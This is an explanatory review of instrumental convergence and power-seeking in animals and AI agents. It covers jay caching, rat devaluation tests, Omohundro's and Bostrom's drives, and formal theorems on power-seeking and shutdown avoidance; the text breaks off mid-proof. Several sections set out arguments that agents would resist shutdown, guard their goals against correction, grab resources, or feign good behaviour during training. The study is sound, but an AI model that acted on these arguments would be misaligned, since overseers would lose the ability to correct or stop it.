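# Instrumental subgoals and convergent abilities in animals and artificial agents

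## Goals, means and abilities: the basic ideas

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different ultimate goals need many of the same means, such as staying alive, holding resources, remembering and planning, and may therefore come to seek them. Writers on artificial intelligence gave the idea its present form. They worry that a machine built for a harmless purpose might still gather resources or resist being switched off. Biologists ask a related question about crows and apes, which last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago yet solve some of the same problems with tools. They want to know whether similar problems led both to evolve similar minds.

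Three robots work in a museum basement. One has to water a fern, one has to photograph a painting and one has to read a thermometer. All three objects are in the same locked room, and the key hangs at the far end of a corridor, out of sight of the door. Although the jobs are unrelated, each robot does better if it first gets the key, remembers where the door is and stays in working order on the way.

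A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The first robot's final goal is a watered fern. An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal, as getting the key does. A *convergent means* is a state, resource or ability that helps with a wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known lists of convergent means. The key is a convergent means only in a local sense, because a fourth robot that has to wind a clock in the corridor doesn't need it. Like the others, though, the fourth robot needs to stay in working order.

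An *ability* is something an agent can do, whether or not it tries to improve at it. A *propensity* is how often an agent does something when it could do otherwise. For example, a robot that can turn a key in a lock has an ability. A robot that picks up every key it passes has a strong propensity for taking keys, which may or may not serve its goal.

### A small model of choice

Proving anything about such agents requires a stricter description, usually a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, actions that lead from state to state with given probabilities, and a reward for each state. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example in which the states are the cells of a square grid, the actions are up, down, left and right,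 and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

The museum basement can be modelled with only four states: at the door without the key, at the door with the key, inside the room, and broken. A robot without the key has two actions. It can force the door, which works three times in ten and otherwise breaks the robot. Or it can fetch the key, which works nine times in ten; otherwise, the robot falls on the stairs and breaks. With the key, the door always opens. Reaching the room brings a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other state has a reward of 0.

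*Expected utility* is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Forcing the door has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Fetching the key has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so an agent that maximises expected utility fetches the key. The calculation does not include the fern, the painting or the thermometer, so the answer is the same for all three robots. The clock-winder, whose reward lies in the corridor, does not fetch the key, because winding the clock at once has an expected utility of 1 and fetching the key first would reduce that to 0.9.

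The best choice also depends on the agent's patience, which many models of this kind represent with a discount factor, γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step the agent has to wait. Forcing the door takes one step and is worth 0.3γ, while fetching the key and opening the door takes two steps and is worth 0.9γ². The key is the better choice only when γ is above one third, so a very impatient robot with the same final goal would force the door. The usefulness of a means therefore depends on the layout, the risks and the agent's time horizon as well as its final goal.

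In a Markov decision process, a policy needs no memory, because the current state contains all the information relevant to the next move. The robots in the basement need memory because they cannot see the door from the hook where the key hangs. Arghal and colleagues let their agent see the whole grid, partly so that memory would not affect their results.

### Three claims under one word

Writers use "convergence" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. Bostrom's 2012 definition combined two of them: that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates these two claims, arguing that an agent with several goals may choose not to pursue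 a means that would serve one of them.

The *usefulness claim* is that a means helps with many final goals. It is about goals and environments, so it can be true even if no agent exists. A calculation or a proof can establish it. For example, one could keep the basement as it is, move the reward from place to place, and count how often fetching the key is the better choice. The difficulty is deciding which goals and layouts to include and how much weight to give each. If the reward were in the corridor in most of the cases counted, the key would seem only slightly useful.

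The *pursuit claim* is that agents with many different goals will in fact pursue the means. It can be supported only by evidence of behaviour, or by a proof about agents that choose in a stated way together with some reason to think that real agents choose that way. The behavioural evidence also needs a control in which the means is useless. Arghal and colleagues included such a control in an experiment where a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, directed an agent on a grid. They told the model what keys and doors do. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent took the key in 100% of runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still took it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.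 It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that this agent mostly takes keys because they open doors. The researchers conjecture that the remaining 17% comes from an association between keys and progress in games, which the model learned from its training text. Testing only the locked-door grid would not have distinguished these two explanations. The experiment used one fairly small model on small grids, but a test of the pursuit claim needs this design.

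The *separate-origin claim* is that agents with no shared source end up with the same ability. In animals this is *convergent evolution*, the separate evolution of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Eyes are the standard example. Animals did not evolve eyes by pursuing them as a goal, so the separate-origin claim can hold where the pursuit claim does not apply. The separate-origin claim needs historical evidence. A biologist has to place the species on a family tree and give a reason to think that their common ancestor lacked the ability. It also helps to show that the species fail in similar ways, since two animals can pass the same test by different methods.

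Separate origin is harder to establish in machines. Networks from different companies often share designs, training methods and a great deal of human-written text. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines this problem for psychiatric states. Rats can stop trying to escape after shocks they could not control. A language model that behaves in a comparable way may be continuing a familiar kind of text, since, unlike the rats, it has read many descriptions of helplessness. In the paper's audit of 43 studies, none of those on machines trained on text had ruled out that explanation with a test. The same doubt applies to a language model that plans or deceives as people do. Agents that learned by trial and error, with no human text, provide much better evidence of separate origin.

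### Measuring what an agent can do and what it tends to do

The separate-origin claim is about abilities and the pursuit claim is about propensities, and a researcher who measures one can easily mistake it for the other. An agent that never takes the key may be unable to lift it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For an ability they use a standard formula from educational testing,

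P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the agent's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band and both too little and too much of the tendency do harm.

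Their example is a system that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. The system is able to compare the numbers in both cases. To limit the effect of ability, the researchers wrote easy questions, on which a wrong answer more likely reflects a propensity than a lack of skill. They found that ability and propensity together predicted the behaviour of language models better than either did alone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how far models use their abilities towards a goal they have been given.

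### Telling a goal from a habit

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever triggers pressing, which was rewarded there in the past. The rat's behaviour ordinarily looks the same in both cases. *Goal-directed behaviour* depends on what the agent expects an action to bring about and on how much it currently values that result. A *habit* is a response triggered by a cue, regardless of the result's current value.

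The outcome-devaluation test separates them. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the first such result using illness in 1981, and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and over several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. A control group also experienced pellets and illness, but unpaired. Finally, all the rats were given the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control group.

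Experimenters withhold pellets in that last stage because a rat that received them could learn on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty, and even a pure habit would fade. Without pellets, a difference between the groups has to come from two things that the rats learned at different times, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. Experimenters can also devalue a food more gently, by letting the animal eat its fill of it just before the test.

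The same test shows that rats also form habits. A rat with a habit keeps pressing for a pellet that it would refuse to eat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews when this happens and shows that it depends on more than the amount of practice. In the common procedure, in which the rat can press for half an hour at a stretch, about 360 pairings of press and pellet can be enough to form a habit. When Bouton's laboratory made pellets available only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 pairings. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food is. With the number of pellets matched, rats that could earn a pellet in every tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn one in only half of the tones stayed goal-directed. Bouton proposes that an animal stops attending to what it is doing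 once the reward is certain. However, when the cue was the lever sliding into the cage, rats formed habits under both arrangements.

Habits may be harder to produce in people than in rats. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. According to Schulz and Scheuber, they tried to do so by training healthy people far beyond what the tasks required.

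The experiments of Balleine and colleagues bear most directly on instrumental subgoals, because their rats had to do one thing in order to be able to do another. Thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever for water (half learned the opposite order). In a single later session, the same sequence earned them a sugar solution. Right after that session, half of the sixteen rats got an injection that made them ill. The others got it six hours later, too late to give them an aversion to the sugar. In a test the next day, without any reward, the rats with the aversion performed the second action, the one next to the reward, less than the other group did, but performed the first action as often. In a second experiment, the rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness did perform the first action less.

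So a rat can learn a two-step route to a reward without the reward's value directly affecting the first step. The rat had to taste that the sugar was now bad before the earlier, purely preparatory action lost its appeal. This is very different from a robot working out that it needs a key to reach its goal behind a door. Passing a devaluation test shows that one action depends on the current value of one expected result, but it doesn't show how many steps ahead the animal can look.

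Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the test for machines. An experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then either set the reward for an outcome to zero or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and test both copies without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a machine could solve such a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone would settle little. They would therefore also want to switch off the pathway that links cue to response and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again.

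### Useful means that the agent does not see as means

A greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest, and if someone takes the egg away just after she starts, she completes the movement anyway. Rolling is an excellent means of keeping eggs alive. Geese do it because natural selection favoured those that did, and a goose doesn't need any information that the movement saves the egg. Training can produce a similar fit between means and end in a program. If taking keys led to reward often enough, training will have strengthened whatever in the network produces key-taking, whether or not anything in the network links keys to doors.

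A means can also become an end. In *conditioned reinforcement*, a neutral thing becomes rewarding to an animal because it has come before a reward, and the animal will then work for the thing itself. Thorstad recounts a similar case in which an artificial agent learned to open chests with keys and picked up the goal of collecting keys. During training, this would have looked like a sensible instrumental subgoal, but in places with plenty of keys, the agent gathered keys and ignored the chests.

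This matters in practice for the pursuit claim because behaviour that comes from selection or reward history tends to persist where it no longer helps, while behaviour that comes from reasoning about means should stop. Researchers can look for that difference by devaluing the goal or removing the door. Neither method tests whether the behaviour is useful, since an unthinking routine can also get an animal through winter.

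### Why so much of the evidence comes from jays

*Caching* is hiding food to eat later. Most members of the crow family do it, and some depend on it. Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers get through a long, harsh season mainly on food they hid the season before, according to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021). Hiding food brings a bird no immediate benefit, so caching is a natural place to look for an animal that acts for the sake of a later goal. It is also easy to misread, since a bird with a built-in urge to hide food would behave in much the same way.

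The behaviour also suits the laboratory. Jays hide food without being taught, even in ice-cube trays, and the experimenter can choose the food, the place and the delay. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes the experiment that made these birds famous. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts in one tray and waxworms in another. The birds prefer waxworms, but the worms rot. Birds that had learned this searched the worm tray four hours after hiding the worms and the peanut tray after 124 hours. According to *Time in mind*, the jays were hand-raised, so the experimenters could control which of them encountered rotten worms. Birds that had only known fresh worms searched for worms after both delays. The experimenters also emptied the trays before the test so that smell could not guide the search. Wild scrub jays face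 theft as well as decay, according to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, and they have several ways of protecting their stores, so researchers interested in deception have studied them too.

It is unclear how far caching is goal-directed. Worsfold and colleagues call food-caching birds "compulsive" cachers, and cite work in which jays kept hiding food even when they gained nothing from it. But Amodio and colleagues cite an experiment in which scrub jays learned to stop storing a food that was always spoiled when they came back for it. Jays may have a strong urge to cache that experience can redirect, which would explain both findings. Samples are usually too small to settle such questions. Worsfold and colleagues started with eleven jays but could compare the two delays in only four, because the others would not store both foods,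 stopped storing food or took no interest in the trays.

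## The view that rational agents with different ends share many means

The idea that people with different ends need the same means is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the means they have now to obtain some future good. He thought people keep seeking more power even when they would be content with what they have, because they can't protect it without getting more. The American philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). To compare the shares that a society gives to people who disagree about what makes a life good, he listed *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities, income and self-respect, which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted.

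Hobbes and Rawls wrote about human beings, who all get hungry and live among other people, and these common needs could explain why people want the same things. Writers on AI make the bolder claim that agents with no needs in common would still share means. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates this claim from the cruder argument that machines will seek power because humans do. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a machine with a problematic objective will by default have an incentive to seek power, whether or not it evolved as humans did.

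### The chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on that paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess. Omohundro argues that the robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tried to unplug it.

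An agent that irrationally prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, using time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards. A competitor could also charge it for every trip. According to the expected utility theorem of economics, an agent can avoid such losses only by behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro expects a machine that can rewrite its own code to look for these weaknesses and remove them before anyone exploits them. It would then come close to maximising expected utility, however its designers built it.

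Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about this step. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs. It may even gain by saving the effort of checking every belief against every other. Bostrom also avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

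Bostrom combines the argument about means with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Shared means matter much more if the thesis is true, because intelligence would not lead every agent to the same benevolent goals. A very capable agent might care only about calculating digits of pi, and an observer who did not know this could still try to predict its behaviour from the means it would need.

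### Five means and the argument for each

The argument for survival as a shared means is the shortest. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a robot that is turned off can't play chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. Bostrom states the conditions more clearly. If an agent's goal extends into the future and the agent expects that its own presence then will help achieve it, the agent has a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on its own existence. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot would harden its body, keep spare copies of its data in different places and perhaps copy itself. It might also harm anyone trying to unplug it, because its utility function covers only chess and includes no penalty for harming people.

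An agent has a reason to keep its goals because it judges any change to them by the goals it has before the change. If an engineer rewrote the chess robot to value checkers as well, it would play less chess. That is worse by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the rewrite. This applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent drops subgoals whenever it learns of better ones. Bostrom thinks that keeping goals may matter more than survival for software. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little if one copy stops running, but a copy with different goals would not carry on its work.

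Agents sometimes have reason to change their final goals rather than preserve them. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would trade with it. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and applies only to situations that will almost never arise. Omohundro adds the case of a defeated military system that accepts some changes to its goals because the alternative is destruction. In several of these cases, the change serves the goals the agent already has.

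Better thinking helps an agent choose actions that achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Omohundro compares improving one's thinking to an investment. The agent spends resources once to find a faster algorithm and benefits for as long as it runs. But the benefit has to exceed the resources spent. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He uses it to illustrate that an agent may prefer less intelligence when intelligence takes many resources and its situation no longer demands much. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own either. Bostrom expects a very strong incentive to improve when an agent's goals are almost unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence. Self-improvement can also conflict with goal preservation, because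 an agent that rewrites itself might change its goals by accident. Omohundro answers that such agents would first study themselves in detail. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes the conclusion that agents will seek to improve themselves and presents the incentives as more complicated than in the classic arguments.

Bostrom defines technology as more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. The argument that agents will seek it resembles the one for better thinking, and again the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks, including the effort of learning the new method. Whether a technology is an improvement can depend on who is judging. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms were against their interests. Bostrom therefore expects a *singleton*, an agent with no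 serious rivals that can decide global policy alone, to have the clearest incentive to seek better technology. Even a singleton might avoid some technologies. A world government unsure of its own stability, for instance, might not develop tools that would help rebels.

Resources come last on Bostrom's list. Matter, energy, space and time can contribute to almost any project. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. The products may share no kinds of atom, but the best way to transport energy to one factory is probably the best way to transport it to the other. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and then to check the check. Each check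 is less useful than the one before, but the agent continues as long as nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. This assumes that the agent gives up almost nothing by using more resources. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to get or use resources may not find more of them worth the effort, and that competition from agents of similar strength could change the calculation in ways that are poorly understood.

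All five arguments keep a goal fixed and compare an agent that has a given means with one that lacks it. This comparison can show that the agent has a reason to pursue the means, but not how strong the reason is or how many goals produce it. *AI prediction case study 5* divides Omohundro's thesis into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a stronger claim, that it very likely would. The case study finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim. Getting closer to the stronger one requires counting how many goals give an agent reason to pursue these means.

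### Three goals in four

A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. On the left is a storeroom, and on the right is a hall that leads to a library, a kitchen and a workshop. Whichever room the robot enters, the door locks behind it for good. The robot is very patient, so only the room where it ends up matters. Its goal is unknown, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it prefers.

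Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best one for the robot, and three of them are to the right, so the best room is to the right three times in four. The robot goes right because the room it wants is usually there, whether or not it values having a choice.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this count into a general theory for Markov decision processes. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, they define "most reward functions" by taking one and relabeling the states in every possible way. Suppose a goal gives the four rooms 9, 5, 2 and 1 points. There are 24 ways to distribute those numbers among the rooms. The storeroom gets the 9 in 6 of them, and a room on the right gets it in the other 18. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers, so the method doesn't require choosing a probability for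 each goal.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all relabelled versions of a reward function its *orbit*. In their usage, most reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. This is a little weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because a tie is enough. The fork also meets a further condition, which guarantees that in at least some orbits more versions favour right than left.

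The proof pairs each version in which the robot should go left with one in which it should go right. Each has a different partner. When the storeroom is the best room, swapping its reward with the library's makes the library best, so the robot should go right. Left therefore cannot be the better choice in more versions than right. Right is the better choice in more versions overall because the robot should also go right when the kitchen or the workshop is best.

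### Visit distributions and the formula for power

Real environments have loops, chance events and states that an agent passes through on its way elsewhere, so counting rooms is not enough. Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by what each policy would lead it to visit. For a policy π that starts in state s, the *visit distribution* is

f(γ) = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …],

where eₜ is a list with a 1 for the state that the agent occupies at step t and a 0 for every other state. The discount factor γ makes later visits count for less, and E takes the average over chance events.

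A robot that goes left has a visit distribution with 1 for the fork and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) for the storeroom. A robot that goes right and enters the library has 1 for the fork, γ for the hall and γ²/(1 − γ) for the library. The value of a policy is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state. Four visit distributions are possible from the fork, three from the hall and one from the storeroom, which fits the intuition that the robot has more options in the hall than in the storeroom. Turner and colleagues ignore any visit distribution that no reward function makes uniquely best. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two places never does strictly better by moving back and forth between them.

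Power, in their sense, is how well an agent can do on average over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward any policy can achieve from there. E is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

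For the fork, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In the storeroom the robot can only stay, so V* − R is the storeroom's reward times γ/(1 − γ). The scaling factor cancels the γ/(1 − γ), so the storeroom's power is its average reward, 1/2. From the hall the robot can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the hall's power is 3/4. The share of goals that favour going right is also 3/4, but the two values match only because the rewards are uniformly distributed.

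A different distribution can reverse the ranking. If every reward function in it put all its reward on the storeroom, the storeroom would have more power than the hall. Turner and colleagues therefore relabel whole distributions as well, and show that the hall has at least as much power as the storeroom for most of the relabelled versions.

### What the theorems prove about switching off

One of the two main results applies to agents with any degree of patience. If the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, then for most reward functions the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal, and it tends to lead to more power. The theorem also requires that the agent can't return to the choice after taking the action with fewer options, or reach the same places by a third route.

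The requirement of an exact copy is strict, and the corridor does not meet it. The storeroom is one step away and the rooms on the right are two, so no relabelling turns the visit distribution for the storeroom into one for the library. If the builders put a lobby in front of the storeroom, the distances match and the theorem applies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

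The other theorem needs much less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the limit as γ approaches 1. That average depends only on where the agent spends its time in the long run, not on the route it takes to get there. If one set of long-run destinations contains a relabelled copy of another set, and neither overlaps with the remaining destinations, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. The fork example meets these conditions even without a lobby.

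A shut-down agent stays in one state for good. Suppose a robot could settle permanently in any of 1,000 states, one of which is being off. By the same count as before, if no two rewards are equal, being off is the best destination in only 1 of every 1,000 relabellings. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game that can end when a ghost catches the player. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function. When a ghost is waiting on the left, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid going left, although very few of them resemble the game's own score.

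The same count applies to every other single state, so the robot is just as unlikely to settle in a particular corner of a room. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it. The robot can pass through a corner on the way to somewhere better, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to avoid corners.

The optimal policy also does not always go where power is greatest. Turner and colleagues construct a case with three final destinations. Going north leads to a place with a power of 3/4, from which the agent can reach all three. Going north-east leads to a place with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two, but more directly. Going north-east is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going north first is a detour unless the third destination is the best.

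These results concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend to the imperfect policies that training produces, but they do not prove this. They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, though they write that they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to take power from others. Their count gives every relabelling equal weight, whereas designers try to choose a good reward function. Some philosophers, including Thorstad, doubt that the theorems support much concern about catastrophe.

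### Resources, imperfect agents and training

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent assigns resources to regions, acts in each of them, and may gain or lose resources as a result. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's final state does not affect the sum. Benson-Tilsen and Soares examine whether the agent would leave such a region alone.

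Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a *cheap lunch* as a series of actions in a region that needs resources to start but eventually returns at least as many as it used. For example, solar panels eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there yields resources that allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region. This can be true even if the agent cares a little about the region. If it could lose at most 5 units of utility there and would gain 6 elsewhere, every optimal strategy still uses the region.

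Their toy example, the Bit Universe, consists of rows of cells that each contain a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives the rows different weights. In a row with a weight of zero, it burns every cell, or all but one, as long as the other rows started with enough 0s for it to use the energy on. In a row with a positive weight, it leaves at most one 0. In either case, it would probably destroy any particular pattern of 0s and 1s that someone wanted the row to keep.

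In this model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more than taking by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to answer writers who expected intelligent machines to cooperate because cooperation is useful. They prove a result about taking resources, which Turner and colleagues do not, but it depends mostly on the model's assumptions. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do, and other agents appear only as part of the environment. They describe their theorems as mathematically easy. Survival is awkward to represent in the model because the agent is outside the universe it acts on.

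*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It considers any rule that chooses an outcome according to an adjustable setting. Roughly, a rule is *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6, chooses outcome A if the number is 1, and chooses outcome B otherwise. The rule is not intelligent, but swapping 1 with any other number redirects it from A to B, and it chooses B for five of the six settings. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the paper's argument does not apply to it.

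The same pairing argument therefore works for many decision procedures, provided that the setting steers the choice. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that contains both papers, Turner (2022) argues that useful training methods are often retargetable, since their purpose is to produce different behaviour for different tasks. The thesis also describes a lower bound on the tendency, which rises as more power is at stake. For example, if the corridor had 99 rooms on the right, 99 goals in 100 would favour going there.

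All these counts are about goals in general, but training shapes the goals of a trained system. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

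The corridor helps to explain why training might not remove the problem. Suppose that all of a robot's training took place before the fork. Its rewards would be consistent with any preferences about the four rooms, so a count over the remaining goals would again give three in four. But goals that are consistent with training need not be equally likely. A training method could heavily favour some of them, such as those under which the robot stops when asked, and the count would then be a poor guide. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts instead that training would reinforce misaligned goals, because a system with such goals would behave well while it expected penalties for misbehaviour, and so earn high reward. No theorem settles whether training would work this way.

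### Power without a known goal

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect rewards step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result that allows an agent to have any preferences over final outcomes. The agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every possible final outcome. Tarsney compares positions in the tree by comparing the sets of lotteries available from them.

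Tarsney adopts the field's standard assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, but is sceptical of the argument that any highly optimised agent must do so. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney gives it a *randomly generated utility function* that meets three conditions. First, no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility. Second, every region of possible utility functions has some chance of occurring. Third, the agent has probability zero of being indifferent between all outcomes, since an agent without preferences would hardly be an agent. The agent chooses at random between options of equal expected utility.

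Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the three conditions.

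There are four ways to make "more power" precise, and they lead to different strengths.

| Relation | When position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so A extends the possibilities in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
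| Permuted inclusion | A's set includes B's set after a relabelling of outcomes, and more besides | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | B's set lies strictly inside A's set after a relabelling of outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

Inclusion means an agent has no reason to choose B over A, because it can do anything in A that it could do in B. But it might be indifferent, since it may gain nothing from A's extra lotteries. Interiority rules out indifference because, whatever B's best lottery is, A offers one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An agent would even accept some risk to get A. If B is worth 0.5 to it, A 0.8 and a failed attempt 0, it will try for A as long as the chance of failure is below 0.375.

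Relabelling extends the comparison to positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the conclusion. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels of the first two outcomes are swapped, going down includes everything that going up offers, plus another option. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either. The extra option makes going down more attractive to the second agent, but that agent would have gone down without it. Permuted inclusion is also all that applies to the fork with one room on the left and three on the right. A direct count there gives a random agent a three in four chance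 of going right, so the general guarantee can be much weaker than what is true in a particular case.

A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Survival is therefore better by inclusion, the simplest relation, and typically by interiority too. Tarsney allows that this idealises a little, since the world may treat a passive survivor differently from a dead agent. Resources such as money, energy and computing power can fall under interiority if they make every outcome easier to bring about, but this is a stronger idealisation because few resources help with everything.

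### Why free information never hurts

An older result, which Tarsney credits to I. J. Good (1966), covers information. According to *Good's theorem*, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors. The exit is behind the red door with probability 0.6 and behind the blue door with probability 0.4, and finding it is worth 1. Without further information, the robot opens the red door, for an expected value of 0.6. If it can first read a sign that points to the correct door eight times in ten, following the sign raises the expected value to 0.8. If the sign were correct only half the time, following it would be worth 0.5, but the robot could ignore the sign, open the red door and still expect 0.6.

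The general proof has the same structure. Let x be what the agent learns, a an action and U(a | x) the expected utility of a once the agent knows x. Then

E[max U(a | x)] ≥ max E[U(a | x)],

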